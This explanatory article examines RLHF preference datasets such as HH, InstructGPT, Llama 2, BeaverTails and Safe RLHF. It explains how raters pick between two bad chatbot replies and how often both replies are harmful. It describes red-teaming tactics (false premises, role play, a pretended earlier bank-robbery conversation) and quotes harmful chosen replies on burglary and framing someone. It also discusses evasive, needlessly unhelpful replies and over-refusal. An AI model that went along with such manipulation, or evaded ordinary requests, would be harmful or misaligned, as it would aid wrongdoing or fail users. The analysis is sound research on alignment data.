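# Choosing between two bad chatbot replies: how human preference labels trade harmlessness against helpfulness

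## What is a preference label, and why are both replies sometimes bad?

A preference label records which of two replies to the same prompt a person picked. Companies that build chatbots collect many of these labels and train their systems on them. The labels influence how well a chatbot answers and which requests it refuses.

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program that has learned from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. That text includes patient explanations, insults and instructions for crime, and a model fresh from this first stage of training can produce any of these. Preference training is one of the main ways to narrow the range. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on people to compare replies because nobody can write a formula for a good one. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on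 RLHF, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one.

Comparison works less well when neither reply is acceptable. Both may be harmful, both may be useless, or one may be harmful and the other useless. The rater usually still has to pick a winner in these both-bad pairs.

### From two replies to a trained chatbot

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard procedure. Developers first fine-tune the raw model on good examples of the task, such as well-written dialogue. They then give it a prompt and draw two replies, which differ because the model picks each next word partly at random. A rater reads both and picks one, which becomes the "chosen" reply, while the other becomes the "rejected" one.

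The developers use many such picks to train a reward model, which is often a copy of the language model with an extra layer that turns a prompt and a reply into a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until chosen replies tend to score higher than rejected ones. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which only the difference between the two scores matters. Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, called the reward model a "preference model" in its early papers.

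In the last phase the raters are gone. The chatbot writes replies to a large stock of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and a learning algorithm changes the chatbot so that high-scoring replies become more probable. Developers normally subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, because the reward model is reliable only on text that resembles what raters saw:

total reward = score − λ × D

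Here D measures how far the chatbot's probabilities have moved from their starting point, and λ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set λ at 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the penalty, so in their case the score determined nearly all of how the chatbot changed. They ran this phase on 137,000 prompts from their labelled data and another 369,000 that a language model had written. A rater's choice between two replies can therefore affect replies to many prompts that no rater saw.

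Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains the chatbot without a separate reward model by making each chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. DPO uses the same pairs, so any flaws in them still affect the chatbot.

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published their labels, now called the HH dataset, for "helpful and harmless". It holds about 160,000 training pairs, nearly three quarters of them in the helpful part. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of the dataset, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on it. The data are old for the field, but outsiders have few alternatives. Lambert writes that, as of 2026, no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected them.

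### Helpful, harmless, and the replies in between

Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had already proposed working definitions of the two words in the dataset's name in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021). A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt to do the task or answer the question, as long as that does no harm. It is concise, asks for details it needs, and suggests a better approach when the request is ill-informed. A harmless assistant is neither offensive nor discriminatory, politely refuses to help with dangerous acts, and takes care with sensitive or consequential advice. They also warn that what people consider harmful varies with culture and context, and that the two aims will clash whenever a user wants help with something harmful. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook from August 2026, still lists this clash among the common sources of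 error in preference data.

Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, and gave them two separate tasks. In one, people asked the assistant for help with something and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, known as red-teaming, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply. The training data labels the reply they didn't pick as the chosen one, so "harmless" in this dataset means less harmful than the other reply.

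Several different replies can win on that standard. Most people would hope for an explained refusal, which declines, gives the reason and, where possible, offers safe help. Bai and colleagues nicknamed a model that could do this well a "hostage negotiator", since it might talk the user out of a harmful plan. A harmful reply, at the other extreme, helps with a harmful aim or is itself abusive, dangerous or discriminatory.

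An evasive reply, typically "I can't answer that," avoids the request without saying why. It does no harm but tells the user nothing useful. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, gives the example of an assistant that answers every question with "I don't know," which makes it harmless but completely useless.

A non-answer is harmless only because it fails to answer the request. It may be irrelevant or nonsensical, or show that the request was not understood. Chehbouni and colleagues describe a case where a user asks for a list of perverse words and the assistant returns a placeholder, the phrase "one of the words from the list" in angle brackets. The model broke down, and nothing in its reply suggests caution.

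These last two kinds are easy to define but sometimes hard to tell apart. When Bai and colleagues asked their trained chatbot "How do we get rid of homeless people?", it replied that it did not understand and asked the user to clarify. The reply is worded like a non-answer, but a model that handles much harder sentences could presumably parse this one, so the effect is evasive. People can also disagree about whether a reply is evasive or acceptable. Chehbouni and colleagues count a refusal for safety reasons as acceptable even if it comes with little explanation, so a curt refusal may pass under their standard and fail under a stricter one.

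### One request, four replies

Suppose a user asks how to get into a cinema without paying, and that a chatbot might give any of four replies.

- **The detailed tip** describes which door to wait by, when the staff are busiest and what to say to an usher.
- **The vague tip** mentions that people sometimes slip in with a crowd, and that the user could try it.
- **The non-answer** remarks that cinemas show films on a large screen and that many visitors enjoy popcorn.
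- **The explained refusal** declines to help with sneaking in, because the cinema depends on its ticket sales, and goes on to suggest cheap weekday showings, free outdoor screenings and the film shelf at the public library.

Only the explained refusal is acceptable. The four replies make six possible pairs, and in half of those pairs, a developer wouldn't want to show a user either reply.

| Pair in front of the rater | Acceptable reply on offer | Both-bad? |
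|---|---|---|
| Detailed tip and vague tip | None; both are harmful | Yes |
| Detailed tip and non-answer | None; one is harmful, one useless | Yes |
| Vague tip and non-answer | None; one is harmful, one useless | Yes |
| Detailed tip and explained refusal | Explained refusal | No |
| Vague tip and explained refusal | Explained refusal | No |
| Non-answer and explained refusal | Explained refusal | No |

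A rater who cares about harm and a rater who cares about real usefulness can agree when the explained refusal is one of the options, but without it they disagree. Between the detailed tip and the non-answer about popcorn, someone who looks for the reply that does what the user asked will pick the tip, and someone who looks for the less harmful reply will pick the non-answer. Both are following a sensible rule. Choosing between the two tips is a subtler problem. The vague tip is less harmful precisely because it is less informative, so a rater who prefers it is rewarding a bad assistant for doing its job poorly.

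Replacing the non-answer with "I can't answer that" would change little in the table. If the chatbot produced two remarks about popcorn, both replies would be bad, though neither would be harmful.

### Where both-bad pairs come from

Both replies are sometimes bad largely because of the prompts. Bai and colleagues told their red-teamers to try to make the assistant behave badly, and suggested tricks such as pretending that the assistant had given useful advice the day before on robbing a bank, then asking for more. When Chehbouni and colleagues grouped the resulting prompts by topic, they found clusters on theft, drugs, violence, racist language, sexual content, invasions of privacy and harmful pranks. A prompt that drew two polite refusals had failed to do what the red-teamers wanted, so the collection leans towards prompts on which the assistant does badly. Some prompts didn't suit this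 goal. One asked whether time flows only forward, and it is hard to see how any reply to that could be harmful.

The models that wrote the replies were also weak, and they shared the same weakness. In the harmless part of the data, about 42,000 of some 44,000 comparisons came from the earliest system Bai and colleagues had available, a language model trained to respond as if a set of sample conversations preceded every prompt. It had no training on human preferences. Askell and colleagues, who developed this technique, had written fourteen such conversations, none of which showed the assistant refusing to help with something dangerous. They observed that their models often avoided harm anyway, but that tendency is little protection against determined red-teamers. Later, better systems supplied the other 2,000 or so harmlessness comparisons. Replies from systems that had gone through full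 RLHF went only into the helpful part.

Developers draw both replies from the same model or from close relatives because, as Lambert explains, models differ in how they write, and training works better on comparisons between replies like those the chatbot itself produces. As a result, the two candidates share their faults. If a model gives an acceptable reply to some prompt with probability p, and the two draws are independent, both replies are bad with probability (1 − p)². At p = 0.2 that is 64 per cent, and at p = 0.5 it is 25 per cent. In practice p varies between prompts, which makes bad pairs more common for the same average p. For example, if half the prompts always draw good replies and half always draw bad ones, the average p is still 0.5, but both replies are bad in half of all pairs.

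Both replies can also be bad because of earlier choices in the conversation. A conversation in the HH data typically contains about four comparisons, and the reply that the rater picks becomes part of the prompt for the next one. In the helpfulness task, this improves the conversation. In red-teaming, where people picked the more harmful reply, it makes the conversation worse, and by the third or fourth turn the assistant may already have agreed to everything. Bai and colleagues chose this design so that red-teamers could fully exploit the model, but later regretted its effect on training. They advised others to let people pick the reply that improves the conversation.

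Two real pairs show this drift. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, quote a conversation about robbing a neighbour's house in which the assistant has already suggested ways in. The user asks whether to go late at night. The chosen reply discusses the timing and which goods to leave alone, and the rejected one calls the idea worth a try. Chehbouni and colleagues found a conversation in which a self-described detective wants someone to frame for murder and has chosen a homeless man in jail. The rejected reply proposes accusing the man of an earlier killing as well. The chosen reply, which the dataset stores as the harmless one, asks whether the user has no homeless friends to choose from. To refuse and explain why at that point, the assistant would have had to reverse what it had just said, and neither sampled reply did.

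Both replies can be bad even when the user means no harm, simply because the model is not good enough. Yeh and colleagues also describe a user who patiently explains the joke about why six was afraid of seven (because seven "ate" nine). The chosen reply digresses into Chinese mythology, and the rejected one asks what the homophone is.

### What the label leaves out

A labelling task with no option for "equal" or "both bad" is a forced choice. The HH interface came close to this, because raters marked their preference on an eight-step scale with no midpoint. Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons in which the rater expressed only the weakest preference. This presumably removed some pairs of about equally bad replies, but it could not remove pairs in which one bad reply was clearly worse. They treated every remaining comparison as a plain choice of one reply over the other, with equal weight.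 Some newer datasets don't force a choice. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), for example, lets raters declare that neither response is valid.

Yeh and colleagues argue that without a "both are bad" option, people end up choosing at random or on trivial details. That seems right for the burglary pair but too strong in general. The vague cinema tip is less harmful than the detailed one, so a rater who picks it has given accurate information. Lambert likewise points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the alternatives shown, and that in training a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair when both answers are wrong.

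The label doesn't record how good or bad the two replies were. Chehbouni and colleagues call this an "illusion of choice", because anyone who reads "chosen" as "good" will assume that raters approved of replies they only disliked less. On the cinema question, one rater might prefer the vague tip to the detailed tip, another might prefer the non-answer to the detailed tip, and a third might prefer the explained refusal to the detailed tip. Each record would contain a prompt with one chosen and one rejected reply, and all three would count equally in training. Only the third rater chose a reply that anyone would want a chatbot to imitate, but no field in the data shows this.

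## What have raters been told to choose?

Developers have given raters very different instructions for choosing between two replies. Some asked for the more helpful reply and some for the safer one, while Anthropic's red-teamers had to pick the worse one. These instructions settle much of the trade-off between harmlessness and helpfulness before raters read any replies.

### Anthropic's two tasks

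Bai and colleagues recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and the freelancing site Upwork. They kept in daily contact with about 30 "select" workers, picked mostly for writing varied and sophisticated conversations. A second group from Mechanical Turk worked less regularly and did mostly red-teaming, so many of the judgements about harm probably came from the people with the least guidance. The researchers never filtered workers by how often their choices matched anyone else's.

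Workers on the helpfulness task could read a page of worked examples. In one, a user wants the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. Anthropic called an invented fare of $317 a terrible reply that workers should never reward. It considered "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" good, and a rough estimate with a suggestion to use a search engine even better. Anthropic thus ranked honesty above apparent usefulness. It also told these workers that the assistant should never condone obviously bad or illegal behaviour and should politely refuse highly inappropriate requests, so even the helpful part of the HH dataset contains some judgements about harm.

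The red-teaming task was titled "Make an AI Assistant Say Bad Things". Its instructions asked workers to get the assistant to say something obnoxious, offensive or harmful, but largely left them to judge which reply was more harmful. Anthropic hoped that a large and varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller, carefully checked one. Partway through the project, the researchers sent the select workers a message suggesting that they also treat factual errors on important questions as harmful, and that they test the assistant with nonsense, such as asking why one should add machine screws to pasta. A reply in the harmless data may therefore have lost because it was dangerous, rude or wrong.

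Asking workers to choose the more harmful reply works well when one reply is clearly worse, but it gives them almost no basis for choosing when neither is harmful. A red-teamer is trying to elicit harm, so an explained refusal and a remark about popcorn both count as failures. Bai and colleagues say that a model can learn from their data what not to do, but little about what a good reply to a harmful request looks like.

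They planned to fix this by having workers pick the best reply instead. In early trials, some workers found it confusing to provoke harm and then choose the least harmful reply, and often recorded the wrong choice. The published red-teaming data come from the simpler task.

The workers' choices matched the researchers' own about 63 per cent of the time on about 320 comparisons from the test data, with a margin of error of about five points either way. Choosing at random would give 50 per cent. Bai and colleagues call the agreement poor, though they suspect that the sample was harder than the data as a whole. The sample also combined the helpful and harmless data, so we can't tell from this figure how often people agree about harm, let alone about pairs in which both replies are bad.

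Low agreement doesn't always mean a worker was careless. When the researchers had workers review each other's conversations, those who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores because they faced harder choices.

### OpenAI's change of priorities

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022), OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, including the data for the reward model, even if a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, "since this is what we really care about".

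The researchers explain that any other training priority would have forced them into difficult design decisions, which they left for later. The right amount of refusing depends on how risky an application is, and a model that learns to refuse may also start refusing innocent requests. OpenAI was already worried about over-refusal, so at this stage it left refusals largely out of the training priorities.

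Ouyang and colleagues also had trouble defining "harmful". They first asked labellers whether a reply was "potentially harmful", but dropped the question because labellers had to guess too much about how people would use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether a reply would be inappropriate from a customer assistant, or whether it denigrated a protected group. Anthropic had dealt with the same vagueness by relying on workers' intuitions.

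For the final evaluations, OpenAI instructed labellers to usually prefer the more truthful and harmless reply. They were to choose the more helpful one if it was much more helpful, it was only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject was not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, they were to ask themselves which reply they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

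The contractors also ranked between four and nine replies at a time, and a ranking of K replies yields K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, or 6 to 36 per prompt. Having more replies makes it more likely that at least one is acceptable. In the earlier example, where each reply had a 0.2 chance of being acceptable, the chance that all of them are bad falls from 64 per cent with two replies to about 13 per cent with nine. But the share of both-bad pairs in the training data stays at 64 per cent on average. When only one reply out of nine is acceptable, 28 of the 36 comparisons are still between two bad replies.

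Labellers who produced the training data agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, and those in a separate group about 77 per cent. Both figures are well above Anthropic's 63 per cent, but they measure agreement among contractors, not between contractors and researchers. The prompts were also mostly everyday requests, nearly half of them for a piece of writing.

### Safety as a question of its own

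By 2023 other developers were asking raters about safety separately from helpfulness. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for its chatbot this way (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, *Llama 2*, 2023). Detailed instructions for making a bomb could count as helpful while being unsafe, so Meta gave raters different guidelines for each quality.

In the safety stage, annotators wrote a prompt that they believed would draw out unsafe behaviour, then picked the safest reply. Meta suggested topics, such as theft or medical advice, and styles of attack, such as role play or a false premise. This combination of tasks had confused workers in Anthropic's trials, but Meta had tested its annotators on sensitive topics before hiring them and had described a good reply to a risky prompt. Such a reply would deal with any immediate danger, explain the risks, then add further information if possible,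 which is close to an explained refusal.

Touvron and colleagues also recorded whether each reply was safe, and left out every pair in which the annotator had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one. They reasoned that people would prefer the safer reply anyway. They may well be right, but the remaining data can't be used to test this, because the filter removed the labels that would count against it. Meta's written rule that harmlessness comes before helpfulness was for people writing example answers, not for people choosing between replies.

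Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University asked annotators to judge both the helpfulness and the harmlessness of the same replies. For *BeaverTails*, they had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer red-teaming prompts, most of them from Anthropic. At first, annotators judged safety and ranked the replies in a single step. Annotators and researchers disagreed so much about what a harmless reply to a harmful prompt looks like that a large part of the rankings was unusable.

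After two weeks they split the work into two stages. Annotators first checked each question-and-answer pair against 14 categories of harm and marked the reply safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the replies to each prompt twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. Agreement in quality checks rose by about 15 per cent.

The two rankings follow nearly opposite rules. For harmlessness, a safe reply always ranks above an unsafe one, and the best reply is usually the one that does most to remove the risk in the question. A simple refusal is safe, but it ranks below a reply that adds advice, facts or legal and moral guidance. For helpfulness, annotators had to set law and morality aside, because "what is important is to get the job done!" If the user wants a plan for a crime, the more detailed and workable plan ranks higher. A well-written reply that misses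 the point ranks below a mediocre one that addresses the question.

Ji and colleagues also describe a non-answer in which a user asks what happened on January 6th and the model describes an election in Ukraine. They mark the reply as safe because the mistake has no bearing on safety, law or morality. However, they treat a reply to a prejudiced question as unsafe unless it objects to the prejudice, even if it is off topic.

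Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same two steps in *Safe RLHF* and illustrated them with a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One reply refuses and mentions the legal consequences, while the other gives a fuller and better organized answer. The first is more harmless and the second more helpful, so the pair gets two opposite preference labels even when raters agree. Dai and colleagues admit that separating harmlessness from helpfulness is artificial and that raters can find it hard to grasp, so they wrote guides with examples.

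Even detailed guidelines didn't make the rankings very consistent. In the larger version of BeaverTails, annotators agreed about 82 per cent of the time on whether a reply was safe, but only 62 per cent of the time on which reply was more helpful and 61 per cent on which was more harmless. The last two are close to Anthropic's 63 per cent, although Anthropic left most of the definitions to its workers. The comparison is rough, since Anthropic measured agreement between workers and researchers. Still, the BeaverTails figures suggest that it is easier to recognize an unsafe reply than to say which of two replies is safer. More than half of the replies in the dataset were unsafe, so many of the rankings presumably compared two bad replies.

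### What a rater could do instead of picking a winner

Most of these schemes gave raters some way to signal that a pair had no real winner, though it was often hard to notice.

| Scheme | What the rater could do | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| HH, helpfulness task | Press one of the middle buttons | Researchers dropped the weakest preferences |
| InstructGPT | Give replies the same rank | Researchers dropped ties |
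| Llama 2 | Choose "negligibly better / unsure" | The pair stayed, with its strength recorded |
| BeaverTails | Add a note or mark the ranking "very uncertain" | The dataset recorded the rater's confidence |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Choose "Neither response is valid" | Researchers excluded the judgement |

Anthropic told workers on the helpfulness task to press a button near the middle if both replies were equally good or bad, "especially if both have serious problems". Bai and colleagues later dropped the weakest preferences, so pressing either of the two middle buttons in effect discarded the pair.

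Late in the project, Upwork workers could also rewrite one of the replies, and the new version was stored as better than the original. This let raters add an acceptable reply to a pair that had none. But rewrites affected less than a tenth of the data from that phase, and the phase included no red-teaming.

Meta let annotators rate a reply "negligibly better / unsure", which kept doubtful pairs in the data. The results for its safety reward model suggest that a model can learn little from such pairs. The model predicted the annotators' choice 94 per cent of the time when they had called one reply "significantly better", but only 55 per cent of the time for "negligibly better / unsure", where guessing would score 50 per cent.

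In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) let raters at the chipmaker Nvidia's labelling contractor choose among six degrees of preference or select "Neither response is valid". The last option was for pairs in which both replies were so bad that picking a winner was pointless. Nvidia's later dataset, HelpSteer3-Preference, kept this option. The researchers offered no option for two equally good replies because they wanted raters to look harder for small differences.

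Three to five people usually judged each pair, and the researchers averaged the three closest answers. In 22 per cent of cases the average still rounded to zero, meaning a tie, and they dropped those pairs too.

Wang and colleagues' data also bear on the worry that a forced choice produces random answers. Raters scored each reply for helpfulness on a five-point scale before comparing the two. When both replies had the same score, the combined judgements still favoured one of them 45.5 per cent of the time. So forcing a choice brings out differences that the scores miss, but more than half of these pairs had no overall winner. Wang and colleagues don't report this share separately for bad replies, where it could be quite different.

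A "neither is valid" button also doesn't exclude every pair in which both replies are bad. A rater who uses it only when neither reply is meaningfully better could reasonably prefer the vague cinema tip to the detailed one, and the pair would go into training like any other.

### The cinema question under each set of instructions

The table below applies the written rules to four pairs of cinema replies and shows which reply in each pair would be chosen. These choices are interpretations of the instructions, which real raters may not follow so closely.

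| Instruction | Detailed tip or vague tip | Detailed tip or non-answer | Detailed tip or explained refusal | Non-answer or explained refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH red-teaming | Vague tip | Non-answer | Explained refusal | No clear winner |
| InstructGPT, training | Detailed tip | Detailed tip | Detailed tip | Explained refusal |
| InstructGPT, evaluation | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Depends on the harm | Explained refusal |
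| Llama 2, safety stage | Vague tip | Non-answer | Explained refusal | Explained refusal |
| BeaverTails, harmlessness | Vague tip | Non-answer | Explained refusal | Explained refusal |
| BeaverTails, helpfulness | Detailed tip | Detailed tip | Detailed tip | Explained refusal |

The instructions alone can change whether a rater picks the detailed tip or the non-answer. The third pair is more worrying because a rater who puts helpfulness first would still choose the detailed tip over an acceptable reply. Better candidate replies therefore wouldn't be enough on their own, since raters also need a reason to pick them.

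Under OpenAI's evaluation rule, the choice depends on how bad the labeller thinks it is to sneak into a cinema. The detailed tip is much more helpful than the other replies, and cinema tickets aren't a high-stakes subject. A labeller who considers the lost ticket sale a trivial harm could choose the tip over the explained refusal, while one who takes the rule against promoting illegal activity more seriously would choose the refusal. The helpfulness task in the HH data also leaves room for judgement, because Anthropic asked for refusals only when a request was "highly inappropriate".

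In the last pair, nearly every rule favours the explained refusal, if only because it suggests cheaper ways to see a film. The exception is HH red-teaming, where workers pick the more harmful reply. Neither reply is harmful, so they have to guess, press a middle button, or choose based on some other dislike, such as irritation at being lectured. Anthropic later added a tie-break against evasive replies in its work on Constitutional AI, but in the original harmless data a worker could prefer a remark about popcorn to the only acceptable reply without breaking any instruction.

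## How often is neither reply acceptable?

In older red-teaming datasets, roughly 35 to 45 per cent of pairs contain two harmful replies. The share with no acceptable reply must be higher, because most researchers counted only harm and treated a non-answer as safe. The share is presumably much lower for everyday requests, but few counts exist.

### The audit of the HH data

Chehbouni and colleagues came closest to a full count. They labelled by hand a random tenth of the chosen replies in the harmless part of the HH dataset, about 4,200 conversations. They used three categories, which they had settled on after reading 400 conversations to see which kinds of reply recurred.

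| Category | What the chosen reply does | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Refuses for safety reasons, or explains the harm and offers advice | 11.8% |
| Unhelpful | Produces nonsense, repeats the question, fails to understand it or asks for more information | 44.5% |
| Harmful | Answers the red-teaming request or expresses harmful opinions about a minority | 43.7% |

The unhelpful category combines non-answers with some evasive replies, since "I don't understand" could be either.

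Only one person labelled each conversation. When the team labelled 400 of them again, Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Given the category sizes, this means the two labels matched about 70 per cent of the time. The totals barely changed, with 184 conversations labelled unhelpful the first time and 183 the second, so the overall shares are more trustworthy than any single label. In one disputed case, the assistant said it wished the Black Lives Matter movement were less confrontational, which one annotator found harmful and another acceptable.

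The harmful share may be somewhat inflated. The researchers accepted the red-teamers' idea of harm and expected acceptable replies to decline to engage. But some red-teamers asked innocent questions, such as what the assistant would write in alphabet soup. If the categories are read literally, a friendly answer to that question would count as a failure.

Chehbouni and colleagues base their "illusion of choice" argument on the 43.7 per cent because they consider both replies in those conversations harmful. They add that the two replies often mean much the same thing, which can leave no meaningful choice between them.

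Only the chosen replies were labelled, so the claim that the rejected replies were also harmful is an inference. If the chosen reply is harmful and the red-teamer correctly judged the other to be worse, the rejected reply must be harmful too. Red-teamers sometimes judged wrongly, so 43.7 per cent probably slightly overestimates the share of pairs in which both replies are harmful.

The audit also allows a rough estimate of how many pairs in the harmless data had no acceptable reply. The chosen reply was unacceptable in 88.2 per cent of conversations, but in some of these the rejected reply may have been an acceptable refusal. Refusals were chosen in 11.8 per cent of all pairs, so if red-teamers guessed between refusals and non-answers, acceptable refusals were rejected in at most another 11.8 per cent. That leaves between 76 and 88 per cent of pairs with no acceptable reply, or fewer if red-teamers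 found refusals more annoying than nonsense.

### Datasets with a safety label on every reply

Other developers asked annotators whether each reply was safe, so there is no need to guess whether the rejected one was. In Meta's safety data for Llama 2, both replies were unsafe in 35 per cent of pairs, both were safe in 47 per cent, and only the chosen reply was safe in 18 per cent.

Meta left out pairs in which annotators had preferred an unsafe reply to a safe one, but restoring them would probably change little. If annotators had done this in one of every ten pairs with one safe and one unsafe reply, the 35 per cent would fall to 34. A bigger problem is that a safe reply can still be unacceptable. Two remarks about popcorn would count towards the 47 per cent of pairs in which both replies were safe, so 35 per cent is closer to a minimum for the share of pairs in this dataset with two bad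 replies.

Ji and colleagues report that 57.3 per cent of replies in the first release of BeaverTails were unsafe, and 55.4 per cent in the larger release. These figures count single replies, so they don't show how often both replies in a pair were unsafe. If 55.4 per cent of replies are unsafe, that share could be anything from about 11 to 55 per cent, depending on how the replies are paired.

Chehbouni and colleagues report that 45 per cent of the preferred replies in BeaverTails were harmful. If they used the harmlessness ranking, in which a safe reply always beats an unsafe one, both replies were harmful in all of those pairs. The figure needs checking, because it is close to the share of all replies that Ji and colleagues report as safe, so "safe" and "unsafe" may have been swapped.

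However, a different calculation gives a similar answer. *Holistic Automated Red Teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early release of PKU-SafeRLHF, a sister dataset of BeaverTails, with more than 300,000 pairs. Only 51,166 of them, at most 17 per cent, were mixed, with one safe and one unsafe reply. The share of pairs with two unsafe replies equals the share of unsafe replies minus half the share of mixed pairs. If 55.4 per cent of the replies in that release were also unsafe, about 47 per cent of its pairs had two unsafe replies.

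In the first round of Peking University's Safe RLHF project, researchers drew three to six replies per prompt from Alpaca-7B and formed about 31,300 pairs. Both replies were unsafe in 44 per cent of the pairs, both were safe in 41 per cent, and one was safe and the other unsafe in 15 per cent.

Unsafe replies cluster on the same prompts. About 51 per cent of the replies in that first round were unsafe. If unsafe replies occurred independently, both replies would have been unsafe in 26 per cent of pairs, but the actual figure was 44 per cent. The Llama 2 data show the same pattern. There, 44 per cent of replies were unsafe, so independence would give two unsafe replies in 19 per cent of pairs, but the actual figure was 35 per cent.

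### Two much higher figures from an AI judge

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) report much worse figures. They wanted pairs with a safe chosen reply and an unsafe rejected one, so they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, label every reply in two public datasets as safe or unsafe. In 43,452 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, it labelled 82.2 per cent of chosen replies unsafe. In 49,388 single-turn pairs from the HH dataset, it labelled 87.2 per cent of rejected replies safe.

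Both figures are easy to misread. Kumar and colleagues also report how many chosen replies in HH were unsafe, how many rejected replies in PKU-SafeRLHF were safe, and how many pairs passed their filter. Together, these numbers determine how many pairs fall into each of the four combinations of safe or unsafe chosen and rejected replies.

| Combination | PKU-SafeRLHF sample | HH single-turn sample |
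|---|---|---|
| Chosen safe, rejected unsafe | 16.0% | 8.0% |
| Both safe | 1.8% | 85.4% |
| Both unsafe | 81.9% | 4.8% |
| Chosen unsafe, rejected safe | 0.3% | 1.8% |

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025) had annotators mark one reply as "better" for helpfulness and one as "safer" for harmlessness, so "chosen" could refer to either label. Kumar and colleagues describe the chosen reply as the safer one. The table supports this, because when exactly one reply was safe, it was the chosen one about 98 per cent of the time. Under a helpfulness label, unsafe replies that did what the user asked would have been chosen much more often.

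A reply labelled "safer" can still be unsafe, but that can't explain a figure as high as 82 per cent. The judge found about 90 per cent of the replies in the sample unsafe, whereas at most 54 per cent of all 265,000 replies in PKU-SafeRLHF are unsafe by Ji and colleagues' safety labels. In a representative sample, the share of pairs with two unsafe replies couldn't be much above 54 per cent.

An unusually harmful sample of the dataset is a more likely explanation than an overly strict judge. Kumar and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with human labels on 200 replies to other prompts, and it agreed on 93 per cent. In 13 of the 14 disagreements, it had called an unsafe reply safe. Kumar and colleagues don't say how they selected the 43,452 pairs from the 166,800 available.

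They also describe the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF as "effectively inverted", and give the example of a question about hiding a license plate to steal petrol. The chosen reply gives a muddled tip, while the rejected one only asks whether anything would help. But by their own counts, such reversals make up about 0.3 per cent of the sample. Usually, the problem was that both replies were unsafe, and in those cases the label may still have correctly identified the less harmful one.

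The HH figure has a different flaw, because its sample must include pairs from the helpful part of the dataset. The harmless part has only about 44,800 pairs, including the test data, and many of those come from later turns. A sample of 49,388 single-turn pairs therefore needs at least 4,500 pairs from the helpful part, and probably far more. A safe rejected reply is not a problem in a pair where someone asks for a recipe and gets two.

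In this mixed sample, the rejected reply was safe and the chosen one unsafe in only 1.8 per cent of pairs, and the reverse was more than four times as common. Kumar and colleagues say that "rejected" in HH means less helpful rather than less safe, and that the rejected reply is "frequently the safer one", but that describes the helpful part of HH, not the harmless part.

The reversals still matter to the "illusion of choice" because they make up more than a quarter of the pairs with an unsafe chosen reply, and in each of them a safe reply was available. When one user asked for Senator Elizabeth Warren's home address, the rater preferred "Sure, what's your question?" to a polite refusal. The proportion may be much smaller in the harmless part, where raters weren't looking for the more helpful reply. But the reversals are a reason not to assume that every harmful chosen reply was paired with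 another harmful one.

### Which counts can be compared?

The most comparable figures, in the first four rows of the table, come from people who judged whether replies to red-teaming prompts were harmful.

| Data | Who judged harm | Pairs with two harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| HH, harmless part | Researchers, chosen reply only | About 44%, inferred |
| Llama 2 safety data | Annotators | 35% |
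| BeaverTails and early PKU-SafeRLHF | Annotators | About 45–47%, inferred |
| Safe RLHF, first round | Annotators | 44% |
| Safe RLHF, third round | Annotators | 6% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF sample | AI judge | 82% |
| HH single-turn sample | AI judge | 5% |

Even the first four rows use different definitions of harm. BeaverTails annotators checked for 14 categories, while the HH auditors deferred to the red-teamers' ideas of harm. The similar results also aren't fully independent, because BeaverTails shares most of its prompts with Anthropic's red-teaming data and its replies come from the same model as those in Safe RLHF's first round.

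The AI judge's two figures aren't comparable because one sample was unusually harmful and the other included ordinary requests. The single-turn restriction also removed the later turns of red-teaming conversations, where pairs with no acceptable reply are probably more common.

Only the HH audit counted useless replies by hand. Chehbouni and colleagues also trained a classifier on their labels and applied it to the harmless replies in BeaverTails, where it marked 19 per cent as unhelpful. If the 45 per cent figure for harmful preferred replies is right, about 55 per cent of preferred replies were either harmful or unhelpful. This is a rough estimate because the classifier was trained on a different dataset.

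### The rate depends on the model and the prompts

In Safe RLHF, the share of pairs with two unsafe replies fell from 44 per cent in the first round to 21 per cent in the second and 6 per cent in the third. Between rounds, the researchers trained the model on the labels they had collected, then drew new replies from the improved model.

Better training explains part of this fall. On the project's evaluation prompts, people judged 53 per cent of the original model's replies harmful, compared with 2.5 per cent of the final model's.

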